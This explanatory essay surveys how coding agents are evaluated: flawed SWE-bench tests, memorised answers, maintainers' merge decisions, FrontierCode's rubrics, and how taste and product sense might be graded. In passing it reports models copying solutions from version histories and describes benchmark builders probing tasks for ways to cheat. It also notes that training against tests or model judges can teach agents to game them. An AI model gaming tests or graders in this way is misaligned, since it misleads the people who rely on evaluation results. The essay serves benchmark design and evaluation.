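Bug fixing is easy to grade because tests already exist, but those tests show only whether a change works. Before a change goes into a project, a maintainer (one of the people responsible for the project's code) reads it and may reject it because it is hard to follow, alters unrelated files or ignores the project's conventions. A change is mergeable if a maintainer would accept it into the main codebase. Until recently, the best-known benchmarks for coding agents didn't check whether changes were mergeable.

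### How SWE-bench grades a fix

SWE-bench came out in 2023, with tasks from 12 open-source projects written in Python. In one task, Django, a framework for building websites, accepts usernames that end in a line break. The agent gets the bug report and the old code, but doesn't see the tests.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the grading. A program runs two sets of tests on the changed code. The first set fails on the old code and passes after a correct fix. For Django, such a test might check that the software rejects a username with a line break at the end. The second set passes both before and after a correct fix, so it catches changes that break something else, such as making Django reject ordinary usernames too. The agent passes the task only if every test passes.

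Some of these tests reject correct fixes. In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called get_annotation, which the bug report never mentions. An agent that fixes the bug but gives its function a different name fails. In a task from SymPy, a mathematics library, the original programmer fixed three bugs at once, and the tests check all three even though the task describes only one.

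In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove such tasks. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of coding agents. OpenAI later audited 138 of the 500 that its model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, and still found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. The other 362 tasks are probably flawed less often, since OpenAI picked the 138 for being hard for o3.

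### Scores above 90%

OpenAI considers the flawed tasks extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person. These tasks, about 82 in all, make up 16% of the benchmark, so an agent that failed them all would score at most 84%. In April 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview. By November, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 98.2%. Unless somebody had repaired the tests, Opus 5.5 must have passed at least 73 of the 82.

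A model may have remembered some of the answers to SWE-bench Verified, since the bug reports and fixes are public. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about the benchmark's tasks, and all three reproduced details they could only have learned in training. Given only the ID of a Django task about usernames, Gemini 3 Flash wrote out details of the description and the fix, including line numbers. GPT-5 could see the answers while asking questions, so OpenAI used another model to check that it hadn't revealed too much. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to stop too.

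Anthropic also found signs of memorisation in Mythos Preview, but argues that they don't explain its improvement. It used a second model to estimate how likely each solution was to have come from memory, then removed the suspicious tasks and scored the models again. At Anthropic's reference setting, this removed 8% to 15% of the tasks in each of three versions of SWE-bench, and Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. This is fairly good evidence that the newer model really is better, but weaker evidence about the flawed tasks, because a model that remembers only the function name a test requires could write the rest itself and escape detection.

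Mercor wrote 50 new tasks in the style of SWE-bench Verified, which gives another way to check.

| Model | 500 original tasks | 50 new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 95.9% | 78.7% |
| Opus 5 | 93.5% | 82.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.9% | 82.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 77.8% | 78.7% |

The four models' scores are spread over 18 points on the original tasks but only four on the new ones. If the new tasks were simply harder, all four scores should have fallen. Memorisation would explain why only the two highest fell, although each new score is based on 50 tasks and could be off by about ten points. Mercor sells newly written tasks, so it has a reason to publicise the weaknesses of old ones.

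OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement. Its tasks need larger changes, but the best score on the 731 public ones rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation, estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Researchers working with AI agents had identified 200 broken tasks, and human engineers had identified 249. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit that put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. The human engineers also judged that 9.4% of the tasks had tests weak enough for an incomplete fix to pass. Before OpenAI withdrew its recommendation, Artificial Analysis had dropped the benchmark because models were copying solutions from the projects' version histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding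 test is broken*.

OpenAI blames many of the flaws on where the tasks come from. A programmer who adds tests to a bug fix is checking that particular fix, usually after a long discussion with other people on the project, so the tests may reject other correct solutions. These ready-made tests let developers evaluate coding agents early and cheaply, but they also lead to wrong grades. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write benchmarks specifically for testing models, which is close to what Foody recommends for law and medicine.

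### What four maintainers would merge

Better tests still wouldn't show whether a maintainer wants the code. METR, a research institute that measures what AI agents can do, asked maintainers directly in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (March 2026). It recruited two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn and one each from the documentation generator Sphinx and the testing framework pytest. All three projects are in SWE-bench Verified.

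The four maintainers reviewed 296 changes by five models, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. The changes covered 95 of the benchmark's tasks, and most had passed its tests. The maintainers reviewed them on GitHub, as they would a real contribution, and either accepted each one or sent it back. METR didn't tell them who or what had written each change.

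The maintainers accepted roughly a third to a half of the changes that had passed the tests, depending on the model. Some of those rejections may reflect a strict reviewer rather than bad code, so METR mixed in 47 of the original human-written fixes, all of which the projects had already merged. The maintainers approved only 68% of these. On average they rated them as 90% of the way to being mergeable, which suggests that many of the rejections were over details.

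METR therefore scales the agents' results to the human ones:

scaled merge rate = share of the agent's changes approved ÷ 0.68

If maintainers approve 34% of an agent's changes, its scaled merge rate is 50%. Even after scaling, maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Averaged over the five models, the scaled merge rate on all 95 tasks was 24 percentage points below the test pass rate, compared with 35 points without scaling.

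The scaling is sensible but rough. With only 47 human fixes, the true approval rate could be from about 54% to 80%, so a raw rate of 34% could scale to between 43% and 63%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. Maintainers may also have recognised some fixes that their own projects had merged. If that made them more lenient, 68% is too high and the agents' scaled results are too low.

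Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the change didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or its code was poor, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's standards. These reasons can show progress that the approval rate hides. Maintainers approved hardly any more of Claude Opus 4's changes than of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures didn't pass the tests, while more of Opus 4's worked but were badly written. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on code quality. The maintainers judged GPT-5's code noticeably worse than the Anthropic models'.

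The gap also varied a lot between projects. After scaling, it was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Since pytest had only one reviewer, its large gap could reflect that person's taste as easily as the project's standards. A company can't look up which of these projects its own team resembles, so its engineers will have to review a sample of an agent's code to learn how much of it they would merge.

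METR doesn't claim that agents can't write mergeable code. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might have fixed many of the problems. The maintainers also reviewed changes for old bugs without their usual automatic checks, and METR tested only one harness. One rule favoured the agents, though, because METR asked maintainers not to reject a change for lacking new tests.

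The models in the study are more than a year old, so we can't assume that maintainers would still reject half of what today's agents write. The study also gives little basis for predicting how newer models would do. Merge rates rose about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but when METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4 points, which could easily be due to chance.

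### An earlier comparison

METR's *Research Update* (2025) had reported a similar experiment on a smaller scale. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers then read 15 of its changes and judged none mergeable as it stood.

Four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had missing or poor documentation, and three had problems with formatting or similar checks. Maintainers in the 2026 study were told to overlook missing tests, so its results exclude the one fault that all four shared. The tasks were also much bigger than those in the 2026 sample. The human versions changed over 500 lines on average, compared with about 17. Because of these differences, the two results can't be read as a trend.

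In the earlier study, METR also estimated that the rejected changes that passed the tests needed another 26 minutes of work on average, about a third of the 1.3 hours that the original programmers typically needed for a whole task. This is a rough guess by people who hadn't written the code. If it is close, an agent whose changes are never mergeable as submitted could still save a programmer time, as long as reading and correcting them takes less time than starting from scratch. A merge rate alone would not measure that saving.

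### Connecting systems and diagnosing failures

SWE-bench tasks require a change to one codebase, but much of a developer's job is other work, such as deploying software, monitoring it and working out why it has failed. *Introducing the AI Productivity Index for Software Engineering* (Hiremath, Kottamasu et al., 2026) cites an estimate by the research firm IDC that developers spend only 16% of their time writing code and building new features.

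Mercor built a suite for some of that work, and Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, reviewed part of the suite. *APEX–SWE* (Kottamasu, Datta and colleagues, 2026) describes its 200 tasks. In half of them, the agent must connect several systems, for example by keeping a customer database and a support-ticket system in sync. In the other half, it must diagnose and fix a failure in software already in use. For these, it gets a summary of a user's complaint, the developers' chat, and logs in which 10 to 20 lines of symptoms are scattered among 500 to 1,000 lines of normal activity.

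The best score rose quickly. In January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro led with 25%, passing 35% of the tasks that involve connecting systems and 15% of those that involve diagnosing failures. GPT-5.3 Codex had reached 41.5% by March, and Mercor listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 67.6% in November. Mercor keeps the 200 tasks secret but has published 50 similar ones, so some of the rise may come from training on this type of task.

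The suite covers more of the job than SWE-bench does, but its leaderboard still relies on tests, such as checking whether an email arrived. An agent passes a task only if it passes every test for it. On tasks that involve connecting systems, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 65% of the individual tests but only 30% of the tasks.

Kottamasu and colleagues also had a model grade the solutions against rubrics, but these grades don't count towards the leaderboard. On the tasks that connect systems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 met 86% of the criteria for fulfilling the request, but only 52% of those for robustness, such as coping with invalid input. That was the highest robustness score of the eight models. A developer could move a model far up the leaderboard without improving these scores, especially if the developer also trains the model against tests.

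### How FrontierCode turns a review into a rubric

Cognition released FrontierCode in June 2026 to try to measure directly whether a maintainer would merge an agent's code. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks for 36 open-source projects. They could base a task on a single past bug fix, combine several old changes, or make up a new request. The agent gets the project's guidelines on testing and style and a short task description, about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro.

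The maintainers then wrote down what they would look for in a review. The rubric covers these questions:

| What the maintainer wants to know | How the grader checks it |
|---|---|
| Does the change solve the problem? | Runs hidden tests |
| Does it break anything, or violate the project's build and formatting rules? | Runs the relevant commands and looks for errors |
| Do the agent's own tests detect the problem? | Runs them on the old code, where they should fail |
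| Does it change only what it needs to? | Checks which files changed and by how much; a model may check where |
| Does it follow good design and the project's conventions? | A model judges the change against a written criterion |

Some of these methods address faults in the older benchmarks. If an agent gives a function a different name from the one in the hidden tests, as in the pylint task, a model can rewrite the tests to use the name the agent chose. This should keep many correct solutions from being marked wrong, though it might occasionally hide a real failure.

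Running the agent's tests on the old code catches tests that pass with or without the agent's change. For example, a test that checks whether 1 + 1 = 2 will pass on the old code, so the grader rejects it. A test that always fails would get through, so the agent's tests must also pass on the new code.

Maintainers mark each criterion as a blocker or a non-blocker. A blocker is a requirement the change must meet before they would merge it, such as a correct result or acceptable speed. If the change misses any blocker, it scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of criteria it meets. This is close to the compromise suggested earlier for medical and legal rubrics.

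The score is therefore lower than the share of changes that pass. If an agent's passing changes earn 80% of the points on average, a score of 34% means about 43% of its changes cleared every blocker.

### Looking for false passes

Before a task went into the suite, its author tried to pass it with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution, as a lazy or dishonest programmer might. Devin looked for further ways to cheat. The author also wrote a valid solution different from the reference, to see whether the rubric would wrongly reject it, and four solutions meant to earn very different scores, from 0 to 100%, to check that the rubric separated them. An experienced colleague and a Cognition researcher reviewed every task, and researchers solved a random selection themselves.

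Lu and colleagues analysed agents' trajectories to compare the result with older benchmarks, and report an 81% improvement. In one place they describe this as a lower rate of false passes than SWE-Bench Pro's, and in another as fewer misclassifications than on other leading benchmarks, which would also include good work that fails. The difference matters to a buyer because false passes make agents look better than they are, while false failures make them look worse. The figure is also relative, so an 81% cut would, for example, reduce 20 false passes in every 100 to about four.

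Each task took a maintainer more than 40 hours. At the $150 an hour that Foody mentions for experts, that would cost more than $6,000 per task, or more than $900,000 for all 150 tasks. Bug-fixing tasks are cheap only if the builder uses the existing tests unchanged. If someone has to write down a maintainer's standards, a software task can cost more than a legal one.

### FrontierCode's scores and its owner

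At launch, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on all three of FrontierCode's overlapping task sets, with 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks, 34.3% on the 100 hardest and 51.8% on all 150. The best open model, Kimi K2.6, scored 3.8%, 16% and 37% on the same sets. Quoting a FrontierCode score without naming the set can mislead, because Opus 4.8's score on all 150 tasks is almost four times its score on the 50 hardest.

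Cognition later revised the suite to give zero to an agent that looks up the solution online, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. In November, Claude Opus 5.5 led Mercor's list of FrontierCode scores with 54.6%, and the next four models were within three points. The list doesn't give the version or set of tasks used, so these scores can't be compared with the launch scores. Cognition's leaderboard has since moved to version 2.0, which Epoch AI lists as a separate benchmark.

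Cognition has a commercial interest in how FrontierCode defines good code. It sells a coding agent, Devin, and benefits if buyers adopt a standard that it helped to define. Devin is also one of the harnesses in which FrontierCode runs models, and Cognition's *Research* says that the company trains its own models for software engineering. Cognition keeps the tasks private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them but also prevents outsiders from inspecting most of the rubrics. Its partner Mercor, which lists the benchmark, sells the kind of expert work that went into it.

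### A request to tidy up warnings

Lu and colleagues published one task in enough detail to show how a maintainer's opinion becomes a criterion. The task comes from jsonschema, a C++ project that prints warnings from many places in its code. The maintainer wants a single new function, LOG_WARNING, to handle them all. The function must add the word "warning:" automatically and print to standard error (the channel programs use to report problems), even if the user hasn't asked for detailed output.

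A test can check each of those requirements. The project's guidelines add more. For example, the agent must run a code-formatting command and add tests if existing ones don't cover the change. A program can check these too.

The difficulty comes from warnings that run over several lines. The maintainer expects one call to the new function for the whole message, which in simplified form looks like this:

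```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes identifiers.\n"
              << "Use it with care.\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly to standard error:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Use it with care.\n";
```

Users would see the same text either way, so a test of the program's output would pass both. But if the maintainer later wants to send warnings to a file, the first version only needs a change to LOG_WARNING. With the second, that change would send only the first line of each warning to the file, and the rest would still appear on the screen. The maintainer required the single call for merging, so Opus 4.8's version fails.

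The criterion is reasonable, since the request was to use the function for every warning and the second line is part of one, but it is less clear whether it should be a blocker. Another maintainer might merge the change and fix the extra lines in a minute, or treat them as a minor style issue. METR's maintainers rejected nearly a third of the human fixes that their own projects had merged, so such disagreement is probably common. In FrontierCode, the task's author decides. Cognition could find out how much the scores depend on that choice by asking a second maintainer of each project to review the same changes without seeing the rubric.

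### What happens before and after the patch

In the jsonschema task, somebody had already decided that users should see every warning, even without asking for detailed output. That could annoy people who run the program thousands of times a day in automated scripts. A good colleague might raise this before writing any code. An agent that did so would gain nothing under this rubric, and it would fail if it stopped to wait for an answer.

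The task also ends when the agent hands in its patch (its set of changes to the code). In a real project, the maintainer would probably ask Opus 4.8 to use LOG_WARNING for the remaining lines, and the agent might fix them within a minute. Another agent might misunderstand the request, or fix those lines and break something else. Both agents get zero because only their first version is graded. A suite could send the maintainer's comments to the agent and grade its second attempt. METR suggests a study measuring how long agents and people take to produce a finished patch.

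A single patch also doesn't show whether the code is easy to build on. The LOG_WARNING blocker is based on a maintainer's prediction that the function may change one day. A suite could test such predictions by giving the agent a second request, such as sending warnings to a file, to carry out on top of its own earlier work. The agent would then have to deal with any shortcuts it had taken. Running a dozen such requests in a row would cost more, and after the first few every agent would be working on different code, so a fixed set of tests would no longer suit them all.

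Even that suite would begin with a request that somebody had judged worth making. Sometimes the best response to a feature request is to point out that an existing feature already does what was asked, or to leave the code alone. An agent that did either in SWE-bench or FrontierCode would fail, because both require a patch.

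## Taste and product sense in software engineering

An agent can build the wrong thing even when its code passes every test and a maintainer would merge it. To avoid this, it needs product sense, the ability to judge what is worth building for users and what to leave out. It also needs taste, the ability to tell which results are better when all of them meet the stated requirements.

### Three engineers and an export button

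Suppose a company sells software that small firms use to track their sales, and 200 customers have asked for a button that exports their figures to a spreadsheet. The company gives the request to three engineers.

Alice builds the button, which is fast, handles every currency and has good tests. Ben phones some of the customers, learns that they want to send the figures to their boss every Monday, and builds a report that the software emails to the boss automatically. Chloe phones them too, and finds that the boss looks at only one number, which already appears on a page the boss can open. She adds a link to that page and closes the request.

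All the code is mergeable, but the code alone doesn't show which engineer did best. If most of the 200 customers are accountants who load the figures into tax software, Alice did best, and Ben's email is useless to them. If most of them really do send a weekly summary, Ben did best, because he saved them a chore that Alice only made quicker. If Chloe is right, her colleagues have added code that nobody needed and somebody will have to maintain for years. But Chloe could be wrong without anyone noticing, because customers told they don't need a button may simply move to a competitor.

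Choosing between the button, the email and the link takes product sense. Taste still matters once everyone agrees on the button. The exported file might begin with a column of internal ID numbers, or it might have customers' names and the latest sales at the top. Both versions contain the right figures, but most people would prefer the second.

Some employers now test engineers for these abilities. LeadDev's *How to hire engineers for strong judgment and taste* (2026) describes how Speak, a language-tutoring company, has candidates build something from an open-ended brief to see which decisions they make. An interviewer at the software company Superhuman asks candidates to design "the best AI toaster" and judges their reasons. At Stack Overflow, candidates who started coding without asking questions failed the interview even if their code was perfect.

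A suite could copy the Stack Overflow rule by including requests that an agent should question. Grading an agent's reasons is riskier than grading a person's, because a language model can write a fluent defence of whichever option it picked.

### Why these judgements are hard to grade

Alice's button and Ben's email may both be good answers. A grader that uses one as the reference solution will fail the other. FrontierCode can adapt its tests to an unexpected function name, but a small change to a test for a button won't make it accept an email.

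Experts also disagree. Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025), in *DesignPref*, showed 20 professional designers the same 600 pairs of mobile screens and asked which screen in each pair was better. On average, two designers picked the same screen 62.4% of the time, against about 50% by chance. They agreed most on forms (72%) and only slightly more often than chance on login screens and media players (54% to 57%). When the designers explained their choices on the most evenly split pairs, some preferred calm screens with few options, while others wanted more information in view. Some thought dark colours looked premium, and others trusted light ones more.

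Some of what experts know is tacit, so a rubric can contain only the part they manage to put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can tell, as when they recognise a face among thousands but can't say how. Similarly, a designer may see immediately that a screen is wrong and work out a reason afterwards, which may not be the real reason.

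The results of a product decision often take months to appear. Suppose 80% of the sales software's customers renew each year, and the export button would raise that to 82%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the company would need about 6,000 customers with the button and 6,000 without it. It would also have to wait a year for them all to reach their renewal date. Most small software companies don't have that many customers.

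The right product choice depends on the company and its users, and the code doesn't record everything the company has decided. *Context-Augmented Code Generation* (2026) tested whether a coding agent followed a team's product decisions on eight tasks. Giving the agent the team's recorded decisions and customers' comments, along with a more structured way of working, raised its compliance by 49 percentage points. Most of the gain came on decisions that weren't visible in the code. The test was very small and covered only one project, and following a team's decisions is easier than making them. Still, an agent may seem to lack product sense only because it wasn't given this information.

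### Kant's objection and Foody's reply

Foody says that taste matters a great deal in fields such as law and poetry, and that the data he most wants from experts is rubrics. On *Conversations with Tyler*, Cowen pointed out a tension between these claims. He said that Kant, in the *Critique of Judgment*, essentially held that taste is what a rubric can't capture. Cowen asked whether Foody was being circular by relying on taste to supply something from outside the model that the rubric leaves out.

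Foody replied that experts don't have to write a rubric. A model can produce pairs of results, and people with taste can choose the one they prefer from each pair until the model has learned their preferences.

Kant argued that no rule could oblige a person to find something beautiful, but he treated judgements of usefulness differently, because they depend on an idea of what the thing is for. So even if he was right, his argument applies better to the look of a screen than to whether customers need an export button. If a rubric can't capture the decision about the button, that is probably because too many facts about the customers could matter for anyone to list them in advance.

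Foody's reply is a good answer to the problem of tacit knowledge. Computers learned to recognise faces from labelled photographs, without anyone writing down the rule that Polanyi said people couldn't state. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) makes a similar case for using pairs, which can draw out preferences that people find hard to express.

Someone has to decide whose preferences count. Cowen mentioned studies in which people often preferred AI-written poems that readers with "taste" considered worse, and asked Foody which side he took. Foody said it depends on the goal. Mercor generally aims for what heavy users of AI products would want, and the developers decide how far to follow the experts instead. Software has a similar conflict because the buyer of a product often isn't its user. For example, a sales manager may love a screen that ranks the staff by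 sales even if the staff hate it.

Cowen also doubted that today's taste should be built into models, since he thinks the best poetry is old. Foody guessed that models will eventually learn the taste of every era and adapt to each user.

Peng, Bigham and Wu's experiment offers some early evidence that taste is partly personal. A model trained on 360 choices by one designer correctly predicted 60.2% of that designer's choices on new screens. A model trained on the choices of all 20 designers, with 20 times as much data, was correct 57.5% of the time. Neither model did much better than chance, though newer models may.

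Comparing pairs has another limit that better models won't remove. A thousand choices between export buttons would teach a model nothing about Ben's email or Chloe's link unless someone included them as options. Much of product sense is thinking of the option that isn't on the list, so Foody's reply works better for taste than for product sense.

### Checking rubrics against designers' choices

Rubrics and paired choices can also work together. Foody told Sequoia Capital's audience that a rubric should rank a model's attempts as people would, and that people's choices between pairs of attempts can be used to check the grader.

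*FigmaEval* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on user-interface design. Agents had to produce 783 screens in Figma, a design program, from 84 app briefs. Three models graded the results on 22 criteria. One criterion gives up to three points for avoiding large, purposeless gaps while allowing deliberate white space. Professional designers separately compared pairs of the agents' designs without knowing which model had made each one.

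When the models gave only an overall score, they favoured the same design as the designers 65.6% of the time. Agreement rose to 71.2% when the models scored six broad qualities, and to 76.6% when they used the full rubric. So written criteria can capture a good deal of designers' taste, contrary to the strongest reading of Kant's objection.

They measure product sense less well. The brief lists every screen the app must have, and an agent gets no score until it has built them all, so an agent with Chloe's instincts would do badly.

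A rubric can also create agreement without showing that it measures the right things. In *WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), two experts compared pairs of working websites. When they could call a tie, they agreed 65% of the time, which rose to 92% once they had a rubric. With ties left out, they agreed 91% of the time even without the rubric, so most of their disagreement was about whether either site was better. The rubric settled that by fixing what both experts counted. On the full set of 654 pairs, the best model matched the final verdicts 70.3% of the time and people matched them 84.6%, though the models date from 2025.

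Paired comparisons are also easy to get wrong. For *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) collected 250 pairs of items such as posters, book covers and descriptions of software interfaces, and three experts judged which item in each pair was better. The better item came first so often that a program that always picked the first item would have scored 95.6%. File names gave away the answer about as often. Shuffling the order fixed the first problem, but the pairs that weren't purely visual were so easy that all five models tested then got every one of them right. Harder pairs would separate the models better, but experts are also most likely to disagree about them.

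A model grader's preferences matter if a developer uses its scores to train an agent. In *DSArena* (2026), three model judges each agreed with human votes on the work of data-science agents about two thirds of the time. People leaned towards agents that finished quickly and produced reports with more visuals, while the judges more often favoured agents that had used more tools and created more files. An agent trained on these judges' scores would probably learn to create extra files that users don't want.

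### Choosing among real proposals

SWE-Lancer, which OpenAI released in 2025, includes manager tasks based on real decisions. A model reads a report of a software problem and different programmers' proposals for fixing it, and passes if it picks the proposal that the project's manager chose.

*SWE-Manager* (Tan, Deng et al., 2026) tested models on 265 of these tasks. GPT-5 picked the manager's choice 44% of the time, or 47% when it could also inspect the code. Random picking would succeed about 27% of the time at most. The paper's own model, which is much smaller and was trained on managers' past choices, reached 53%. Its accuracy fell from 74% when there were only two proposals to 39% when there were six or more.

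The choices were also useful in practice. When the small model combined the best parts of several proposals into one plan, a coding agent following the plan fixed 110 of 198 problems, compared with 96 on its own.

Tan and colleagues read the discussions behind 339 decisions to find out what managers look for in a proposal. Safety was the main reason for 43% of the decisions, usually because the chosen proposal made a smaller change that was less likely to break something. Another 29% were based mainly on how thoroughly the proposal fixed the cause, 16% on how easy the code would be to maintain, and only 8% on how users expected the product to behave.

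The manager tasks therefore seem to measure mostly engineering judgement. They don't test whether the problem is worth fixing, which is what Chloe questioned. Nobody built the rejected proposals, so the manager's choice may not have been the best one, and a model with a perfect score would repeat any mistakes the manager made.

Two readers independently agreed on the main reason for these decisions in 92% of cases. Tan and colleagues had kept only decisions for which the reviewer gave clear reasons, so this agreement doesn't count much against Polanyi, and their sample can't be used to estimate how often managers choose by instinct.

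### Decisions that pay off later

Another approach is to judge a decision by what happened next rather than by what experts chose. For *The Tasteful Agent*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected records of agents doing programming and machine-learning research. They looked for points where two attempts at the same task went in different directions and only one succeeded, or where an agent abandoned a direction and later found a better one. They then showed other models the record up to that point and asked which direction to take.

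The result was 502 questions. A model got credit for a question only if it answered correctly with the options in both orders, so guessing would score 25%. The best of 14 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7%. The models averaged 62.3% when a decisive fact was already visible in the record and 21.0% when the evidence came only after substantial further work. Giving two of the models more time to reason made almost no difference.

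Some of those failures may not reflect poor taste. A sensible direction can fail because the agent carries it out badly, and no one can predict some outcomes. When people reviewed a sample of the questions after seeing the outcomes, 98.8% of their clear preferences matched the official answer. That shows the answers fit the outcomes, but not that people could have picked them beforehand, since most decisions look obvious afterwards.

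Pan and colleagues also trained a model on these questions, and its accuracy on tasks it hadn't seen rose from 30.0% to 47.9%. When it advised a coding agent on 41 such tasks, the agent's success rate rose from 14.6% to 33.7%. These results are encouraging evidence that judgement can carry over to new cases. But the advice had an unusual advantage because it concerned decisions that earlier attempts at the same tasks had got wrong. An agent working on a new request wouldn't know in advance which decisions would matter.

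Poor decisions about how to organise code can also take a while to cause trouble. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) tests for this as the previous section suggested, by having agents build on their own earlier work. It has 36 problems that grow over 196 stages. In March, the best of 15 agents passed 14.8% of the stages, and none solved a whole problem. In about three quarters of the runs, the code became more repetitive and its complexity more concentrated in a few places as the agent went on. Human projects deteriorated less often and by less. Asking agents for better code made their first version up to a third cleaner, but the code then got worse just as fast.

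Programs can easily measure repetition and complexity in code, which avoids disagreements between experts. But these are only signs that code will be hard to change, and an agent trained to improve these measurements might split up its code in ways that don't help anyone.

### What users do

A company with enough users can run an A/B test by showing some of them the current version of a page and others a new one, then comparing what they do. Unlike a paired comparison by experts, the test usually includes the option of changing nothing. It takes weeks, and somebody has to build the new version first, so companies would like to predict the result.

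Experts' taste may not help much in predicting which web pages will win A/B tests. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, Dooskin (2026) reports that 15 experts agreed moderately well on which pages would win, but picked the winners no better than chance. Models that looked at screenshots mostly failed too, although it was possible to identify in advance the cases where they could be trusted. Dooskin works at Squoosh, a company that develops models for predicting these tests.

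In *Squoosh Bench*, published five months later, Pasula, Dramiga and colleagues (2026) reported much better results from another of the company's methods. They trained a model on records of people browsing and used it to simulate 1,000 shoppers for each version of a page. This method correctly classified 84.0% of 318 past tests as a win for the old version, a win for the new one, or inconclusive, compared with 61.6% for the best general-purpose model. Always guessing the most common result would have scored at least 43%.

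Squoosh has an obvious interest in these figures, but another paper gives them some support. *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (Benomar and Perelli, 2026) built simulated users from Amazon's records of real users' behaviour and predicted the direction of 40 A/B test results with 75% to 80% accuracy. With so few tests, the margin of error is more than ten points either way.

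For a web shop, data on what users do may be worth more than experts' opinions. This is less clear for other product decisions. Shoppers usually decide whether to buy within minutes, whereas the value of an export button may show up only when customers renew. An A/B test can also favour a page that tricks people into buying, because it doesn't measure whether they regret the purchase.

### The limit that disagreement sets

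Suppose that one result in each pair really is better, and that each expert independently picks it with probability q. Two experts agree if both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

If they agree 70% of the time, solving for q gives:

q = (1 + √(2 × 0.7 − 1)) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.82

A given expert picks the better result 82% of the time, so a perfect grader, which always picks the better result, would agree with that expert only 82% of the time. A developer who trained the grader to agree more often would teach it the expert's mistakes.

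Using several experts raises the limit, because their independent mistakes partly cancel out. The table shows the highest agreement a perfect grader can expect.

| Two experts agree | Perfect grader matches one expert | Perfect grader matches the majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | 70% | 78% |
| 62.4% | 75% | 84% |
| 70% | 82% | 91% |
| 80% | 89% | 96% |

*DesignPref*'s designers agreed with each other 62.4% of the time, so under these assumptions no grader could match one of them on more than about 75% of pairs. *FigmaEval*'s 76.6% would be at this limit if its designers disagreed as much. *FigmaEval*'s designers probably disagreed less, since many of the pairs compared a strong model with a weak one.

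The limit also explains how a model judge can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a model judge comparing research reports agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while two experts agreed only 58% of the time. At that level of disagreement, a perfect judge would agree with an individual expert 70% of the time, so the model may have been nearly as good as possible. But with only 50 human judgements, its true agreement rate could be anywhere from 54% to 80%.

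The comparison is misleading if the grader and the experts are measured against different targets. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) compares a model judge with the majority vote of human annotators, but compares experts with one another, and concludes that the model reaches 82% of the human ceiling. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) explains that this favors the model because a pooled verdict contains less noise than one person's. In the 70% example, a fourth expert would match the majority of the other three about 76% of the time. A grader that matched the majority 73% of the time would seem to beat the experts' 70%, but it would do slightly worse than the fourth expert.

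The calculation assumes that experts make independent mistakes, an assumption that failed badly for Dooskin's 15 experts. If each test had two equally likely winners, the experts' level of agreement would imply that each was right about 86% of the time. They actually did no better than chance, apparently because they shared mistaken ideas about what works. Dooskin estimates that the 15 experts provided only as much information as about 1.8 independent experts. High agreement among experts is therefore weak evidence that they are right, unless someone has checked their choices against results.

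The calculation also assumes that one result is better for everyone. If some people prefer dark screens and others prefer light ones, neither group is mistaken. The limit applies only to a grader that gives everyone the same verdict, so a grader given each person's preferences could beat it.

### More expert data, or no fixed test

Foody expects models to learn judgement if they get enough expert data, although he thinks taste will take longest. In October 2025 he told Cowen it would be a long time before a model had all the taste of the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. But he thought that within two or three years Sunstein might need a week to find a mistake in a model's answers, and Cowen expected this sooner.

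Some evidence supports Foody. Past decisions improved a small model's choices among software proposals, and the training on agents' decisions carried over to new tasks. Huang and colleagues also trained a small model on 1,485 records of Claude Opus 5 repairing flawed designs. On new tasks, designers preferred the trained model's work to the original model's in 90 of 100 comparisons. Experts helped define the flaws, but a model made all the repairs, so this kind of training may need much less of the experts' time than Foody suggests.

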